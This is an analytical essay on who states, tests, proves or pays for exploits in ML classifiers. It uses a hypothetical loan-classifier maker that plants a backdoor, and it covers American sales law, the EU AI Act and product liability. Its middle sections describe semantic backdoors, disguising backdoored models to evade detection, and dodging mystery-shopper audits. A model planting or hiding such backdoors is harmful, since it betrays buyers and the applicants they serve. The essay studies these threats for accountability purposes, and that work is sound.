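Neither Snoogle nor the bank could have completed the loan classifier's specification alone. Someone still has to be responsible for it, and people use "responsible" to mean at least four separate duties: stating the population and conditions, testing the model within them, proving that no exploit exists, and paying if someone uses one.

Different parties can have these responsibilities. For example, a ladder's maker prints the maximum load on its side, and a laboratory tests whether the ladder holds that load. Nobody proves that the ladder can never collapse, but if it does, an insurer may pay for any injuries.

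With AI, people often confuse the burden of stating the population and conditions with the burden of proving that a model has no exploits, which helps whoever would rather do nothing. If a buyer asks for the conditions, the maker can reply that nobody can prove a model free of exploits. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse the maker from stating the conditions. A buyer can make the opposite mistake and treat the stated conditions as proof that the model has no exploits.

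### What the maker knows

The best argument for requiring the maker to state the population and conditions is that it knows the most about the training. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how unequal knowledge can ruin a market. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale.

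Suppose an honest classifier is worth $300,000 to the bank and costs $200,000 to make, while one with a backdoor is worth nothing. If the bank thinks half the classifiers on sale have backdoors, it will pay at most $150,000. Honest makers can't sell at that price, but Snoogle can, because it also earns money from selling approvals. Akerlof listed guarantees as one remedy, since they move the risk of a bad car to the seller. Unequal knowledge is therefore a reason to make Snoogle pay as well as disclose what it knows.

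Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gives another reason. Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Snoogle can avoid a planted backdoor at no cost by not planting it. But the bank could more cheaply stop the man who got his loan by changing "small business" to "debt consolidation". It could accept only one application per person per month, while Snoogle might have to retrain the classifier. So Calabresi's test does not make the maker responsible for every exploit.

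Snoogle, the model's maker, knows whether it planted a backdoor, but it may know no more than the bank does about weaknesses that arose by accident.

### What the user knows

The bank decides what its loans are for, who may apply and whether staff check payslips. Snoogle could not learn any of this from the weights, and the bank can change it next month without telling anyone. The user is therefore best placed to state the purpose, the population and most of the conditions of use. This also answers part of Wallis's worry about makers who never meet their users.

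The case for having the user state the population and conditions is even stronger when several models work together. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that uses AI systems from four vendors. One system rates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that rating to set its alarm, so a patient rated low-risk has to deteriorate further before the alarm goes off. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from those its vendor tested it with, so it may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Each vendor's description of its own product could still be correct. The hospital knows how the systems are connected, so it is the one that can state conditions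 for the combination.

But a bank may know little about attacks. If it writes the specification alone, it may forget the adversary or copy "none" from a template. It also has less reason to care about mistakes that harm other people, such as honest applicants the classifier wrongly refuses.

A sensible division is for the bank to write down its purpose, its population and conditions, and the kinds of attacker it worries about. Snoogle then has to answer every line with either a claim or the words "no claim", and add any attackers it knows about that the bank has missed. Snoogle doesn't have to prove its answers.

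### A customer in disguise

An independent tester can resist pressure from both a maker who wants to hide a fault and a buyer who would rather not find one. A lending manager whose bonus depends on launching the classifier this year is not an ideal judge of it, and neither is a laboratory that Snoogle chooses and pays.

Even an honest tester may be unable to find a backdoor in a finished classifier. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer protection authority should test the provider's conduct by posing as a customer.

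Ordinary but out-of-place inputs set off a semantic backdoor. For example, a provider could add pictures of fruit and vegetables to an image classifier's training data and label them all "horse". The classifier would do as well as before on its usual pictures of animals and vehicles. A detector would have no sticker or faint pattern to look for.

The authority chooses the training data and the exact training recipe, then orders a model from the provider. It also trains its own reference models by the same recipe, for instance 14 clean ones and 14 with backdoors. It can't just check whether the provider's model matches a clean one exactly, because honest training runs also differ from one another. So it compares how the models respond to the same inputs and calculates a score for the provider's model $\theta$:

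$$s(\theta) = \text{median of } d(\theta, \theta_i) \text{ over the clean reference models } \theta_i$$

Here $d$ measures how differently two models respond. If the score is above a threshold, the authority concludes that the model has a backdoor. The authority sets the threshold at the value that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

Berta and colleagues measure success by the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. Several versions of the method scored 1 on sets of 28 models, especially when the authority had asked for adversarial training. Because the sets are small, a perfect result is compatible with a true score of about 0.8.

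They also tested the method against providers who know it and train the backdoored model to imitate a clean one. On a set of 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, with 15 of the backdoored ones disguised this way, the best version of the method scored 0.72 using 180 reference models, which means it classified about 86% of the models correctly. The best rival detector scored 0.28.

If the mistakes were evenly divided, the authority would wrongly accuse one honest provider in seven, which is too many for a public body. It could instead place three separate orders and act only if at least two of the models looked backdoored. If mistakes on different orders are independent, it would then catch about 95% of providers who always plant backdoors and wrongly accuse about 5% of honest ones.

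Berta and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly 100 times that of training one model. The authority can reuse the reference models as long as the task stays secret, so they suggest that it order through subcontractors and announce publicly that it makes such purchases. They acknowledge that a provider who suspects a test can leave the backdoor out, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests.

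Snoogle may not need to recognise the disguise, because it makes money from backdoors in loan classifiers and has no reason to plant one in a model that sorts pictures of horses. An authority would therefore have to order loan classifiers, but the experiments covered only images. The scheme also fails if the provider trains on its own private data, because the authority then can't train matching reference models. A provider who skimps on training may look guilty of planting a backdoor, although Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about the skimping too.

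Mystery shopping, like any other method, would miss a backdoor that no efficient tester can find even with access to every weight. It could still deter providers who use cruder techniques. It gives a bank some evidence about Snoogle's habits, but not about the particular classifier the bank bought.

### What an accuser should have to show

Accusing a model of having an exploit is easy, and the accusation is often trivially correct, since practically every classifier fails on some input. If a bare accusation were enough to stop a sale, Snoogle's competitors could stop all its sales. It is therefore fair to ask the accuser for a threat model with a realistic attacker. A thief with a copy of the weights who searches for applications that work meets that standard, but there is probably no attacker who could alter forty entries that staff check against documents.

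It is less clear whether the accuser should also have to produce a working exploit. This is reasonable for a weakness like the one involving "debt consolidation", because anyone can test it by submitting the form. For a planted backdoor, the requirement would protect Snoogle almost completely, since only someone with the key can produce an application that triggers it. A former employee who watched colleagues plant the backdoor but never had the key could describe the attacker exactly, yet could not demonstrate the exploit. In such a case, a credible account of the attacker should be enough to make Snoogle open its records.

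The evidence improves once somebody has used the exploit, because the bank then has the altered applications on file. An expert who has the weights can run the signature backdoor's check on the applications for loans that defaulted. With the random-features backdoor, one customer who kept the original application and is willing to talk can reveal the key. So an exploit that nobody could find in advance may be quite easy to prove afterwards, which favours rules about who pays over rules that demand proof before the sale.

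### A duty that nobody can fulfil

Suppose a law allowed Snoogle to sell a classifier only after testing had proved it contained no exploit. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability", because a practical test that clears honest classifiers will clear some backdoored ones too. The regulator would have to either refuse every classifier open to such backdoors or accept a signed assurance, which Snoogle would sign as readily as an honest maker. Accepting assurances may be worse than having no law, since a bank that reads an official assurance will probably be less careful.

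This objection seems decisive against a duty to prove by testing that a model has no exploit, but it doesn't count against a duty to state conditions, to test within them or to pay. Four replies are meant to give the bank some of the protection that the impossible proof would have provided. One is verified training, which is still impractical for large models.

Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from its defective product even if the maker was not careless, and nobody has to prove anything before the sale. Liability also gives buyers a reason to trust an assurance that would otherwise be worthless. Suppose Snoogle sells 100 approvals for $1,000 each, and each one costs the bank $10,000. Snoogle earns $100,000 and the bank loses $1 million. If Snoogle has to cover every loss the bank can trace to it, the scheme loses money when the chance of being traced exceeds 10%. An honest maker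 can give the same assurance much more cheaply, because it risks paying only for accidents and disloyal staff.

The threat is weaker if Snoogle has little to lose. If its owners take out the profits and leave $50,000 in the company, the bank can recover at most $50,000, and selling approvals is profitable even if the bank is certain to find out.

Insurance could provide the missing money. Snoogle's own liability policy would probably cover an accidental weakness but not a planted backdoor, because insurers usually exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose, so the bank would need its own policy. Insurers also prefer losses that are unrelated to each other. If 50 banks each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the chance of more than three losses is about 0.2%. If all 50 bought the same classifier from Snoogle, one key could work at every bank, and the insurer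 might face a 1% chance of losing $50 million at once. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. It would therefore have good reason to ask who trained the model and who supplied the random numbers, so it would act as an independent examiner with its own money at stake.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them. The bank could argue in its safety case that any exploit would do limited damage, without having to claim that no exploit exists. For example, if the bank never has more than $500,000 outstanding in loans that the classifier approved without a human decision, a key to the classifier cannot cost it more than that in unpaid principal at any one time. The drawback is that staff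 must decide on the other loans themselves.

Safety cases can turn into empty assurances too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A bank that has used Snoogle's classifier for years without trouble could easily make the same assumption. The cap on lending is a better argument than a good record because it does not depend on what Snoogle has done.

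### American sales law

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states adopt with local changes, supplies some terms when a contract doesn't mention them. Its part on sales covers goods, and it is unsettled how far that includes software, especially software that runs on the seller's servers. The Code is still a useful model for dividing the burdens.

Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Implied warranty*, the warranty of merchantability requires a merchant's goods to "pass without objection in the trade" and be fit for their ordinary purposes. In effect, if the buyer and seller don't specify what the goods must do, the goods must do what the trade normally expects. This protects the bank only as much as the trade's standards do. No trade would knowingly accept a planted backdoor, but if applicants can fool most loan classifiers by changing the stated purpose, Snoogle's may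 pass without objection even though they can fool it too.

A separate warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. The official comments, which the D.C. Council reprints, give the example of shoes. People ordinarily use shoes for walking on normal ground, but a seller may know that a customer chose a pair for climbing mountains. Conditions of use can matter too. TAG Alliances describes a case in which a lift table failed in a wet environment where the manufacturer had known the buyer would use it. An appeals court upheld an award of damages, although the wording of the code does not clearly cover conditions of use. By analogy, a maker who knows that a bank will pay out loans without human checks might owe the bank a classifier fit for that use.

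Sellers can normally remove both warranties with words like "as is", under the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014). The buyer then takes the entire risk as to quality, according to the official comments on that rule in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*.

A buyer who examines the goods before the contract also loses the implied warranties for defects that the examination should have revealed. According to the comments, a professional buyer bears the risk of defects that a professional would notice, but a simple examination doesn't remove the warranties for hidden defects. If the bank tests the classifier before signing, it may lose its claim over "debt consolidation", because a professional could have tried all twelve loan purposes. It should still keep its claim over the backdoor, because Snoogle hid it too well for any professional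 to find.

According to the comments, if the buyer gives the seller precise and complete specifications, the implied warranties normally apply only where they are consistent with those specifications. A bank that wrote the whole specification itself but forgot to mention key holders could therefore end up worse off than one that wrote nothing. The bank should add a sentence saying that the specification does not replace the implied warranties, or make Snoogle responsible for the lines about the adversary.

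Under Vermont law, a buyer who has accepted goods must prove any breach, so the seller doesn't have to prove that an exploit is absent. The buyer must also notify the seller within a reasonable time after it noticed or should have noticed the breach, and must show that the breach caused the loss. The official comments let the seller answer that the loss resulted from something that happened after delivery. Snoogle would say that the bank's customers lied, and the bank would reply that a lender buys a classifier partly to cope with people who lie.

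According to the comments reprinted by the D.C. Council, even someone who makes a single sale outside their usual business must disclose serious hidden defects that they know about. If the bank learned of the backdoor and then sold the classifier to another bank, it would have to tell the buyer about the backdoor.

### When a user becomes the provider

European law first makes the provider responsible for stating the conditions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The user has a smaller share of the responsibility under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which requires the user to monitor how the system works and, as far as the user controls the input data, to make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

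The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* moves the provider's duties to the user if the user puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank buys a loan classifier from Snoogle, Snoogle is the provider. But if the bank uses a general chatbot to decide on loans, the bank becomes the provider and has to state the population and conditions and test the system.

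Under the version of July 2026, the chatbot's developer must then supply technical documentation, tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair, since a developer should not have to support a use it has ruled out. But the bank must then describe a model whose training it never saw, and it would be sensible to choose another model. A separate paragraph requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will give, which may help if the developer knowingly supplies the chatbot for lending.

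Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses the same software on a different population, the applicants for every job it advertises. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the provider foresaw in its original assessment. Schnurr observes that providers therefore have a strategic choice, because the scope of that assessment determines who has to reassess the system later. A provider that describes a narrow population leaves more of that work to its customers.

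The bank could even become the provider by trying to protect itself. If it retrained Snoogle's classifier to try to disrupt a backdoor, and Snoogle had not anticipated this in its assessment, the retraining might count as a substantial modification. The bank would then be responsible for a model that might still contain the backdoor.

Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. Article 25 sets out who must do the stating and testing, but not who compensates a bank for bad loans.

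### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, holds the maker of a defective product liable even if the maker was not at fault. Software counts as a product, including software that runs on the maker's servers. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to write it into their own law.

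The bank can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for things used professionally. According to the preamble, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. An honest applicant who loses a loan because someone used the key against her would therefore normally have no claim either.

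A hospital patient might have a claim. Suppose Snoogle sells a European hospital a model that detects sepsis, and someone with a key makes it miss a patient's sepsis, which injures her. She would have to prove that she was injured, that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can make it defective. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce Snoogle's liability to her. These rules are more favourable to her than the American sales rules, under which Snoogle could try to blame events after delivery.

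Snoogle can't contract out of this liability, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. The words "as is" would have no effect against the patient, nor would "no claim" in a specification. That seems right, because the patient, unlike the hospital, had no chance to read those words and take precautions.

The directive also eases the patient's burden of proof. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order Snoogle to disclose relevant evidence, and if Snoogle refuses, the court presumes that the model is defective. The court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that she need not explain how the system works. Snoogle may rebut either presumption. This is close to a fair rule for accusers, which would require her to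 make her account credible without having to produce the key.

A maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for hidden exploits, because an undetectable backdoor seems to qualify. It would be absurd if Snoogle could escape liability because it hid the backdoor so well. The preamble doesn't clearly prevent this, since it says that the most advanced accessible knowledge counts, not what the maker actually knew. A court could reject the defence because researchers have known since 2022 that such backdoors are possible, or because a maker could always have discovered a defect it put there itself. A company that had unknowingly built Snoogle's model into its own product would have a better claim to the defence. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds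 of product, and could reasonably do so for models from outside suppliers.

### Who loses the million dollars

In the loan story, 100 people who can't repay have bought approvals from Snoogle, and the bank has lost $1 million. It can sue the borrowers, but they have no money. The table shows where the loss falls under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What decides the outcome | Who bears the loss |
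|---|---|---|
| The bank bought the classifier "as is" | The bank accepted the risk of poor quality, unless it can prove fraud | The bank |
| The contract is silent, under American sales law | Whether the bank can prove a breach of an implied warranty and that it caused the loss | Snoogle if the bank succeeds, otherwise the bank |
| The bank wrote a complete specification but forgot the key holder | The specification may have displaced the implied warranties | Probably the bank |
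| Snoogle promised to pay for losses from any backdoor | Whether the bank can show that the altered applications used one | Snoogle, up to what it owns, then the bank |
| The bank turned a general chatbot into a loan classifier in the EU | The bank is the provider, and the AI Act gives it no compensation | The bank, unless its contract says otherwise |
| The bank relies on the EU's product liability rules | They do not cover a company's lost money | The bank |
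| The bank insured itself against manipulated models | The wording and limit of the policy | The insurer up to the limit, then the bank |

The bank bears the loss in most rows, usually because it didn't get a promise or because the company that made it had no money. The bank would do best with a written promise from Snoogle, some of the purchase price held back until the loans have had time to fail, and its own insurance for the rest.

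No row helps an honest applicant whose approval someone changed to a refusal. She has no contract with Snoogle, she may never learn why the bank refused her, and the product liability rules don't cover her kind of loss. If the bank and Snoogle could settle everything between themselves, they could agree on "no claim" for attacks that hurt only applicants, and neither would lose much. So a public rule requiring someone to state and test the lines about those attacks is easier to justify than one that only protects banks from bad purchases.
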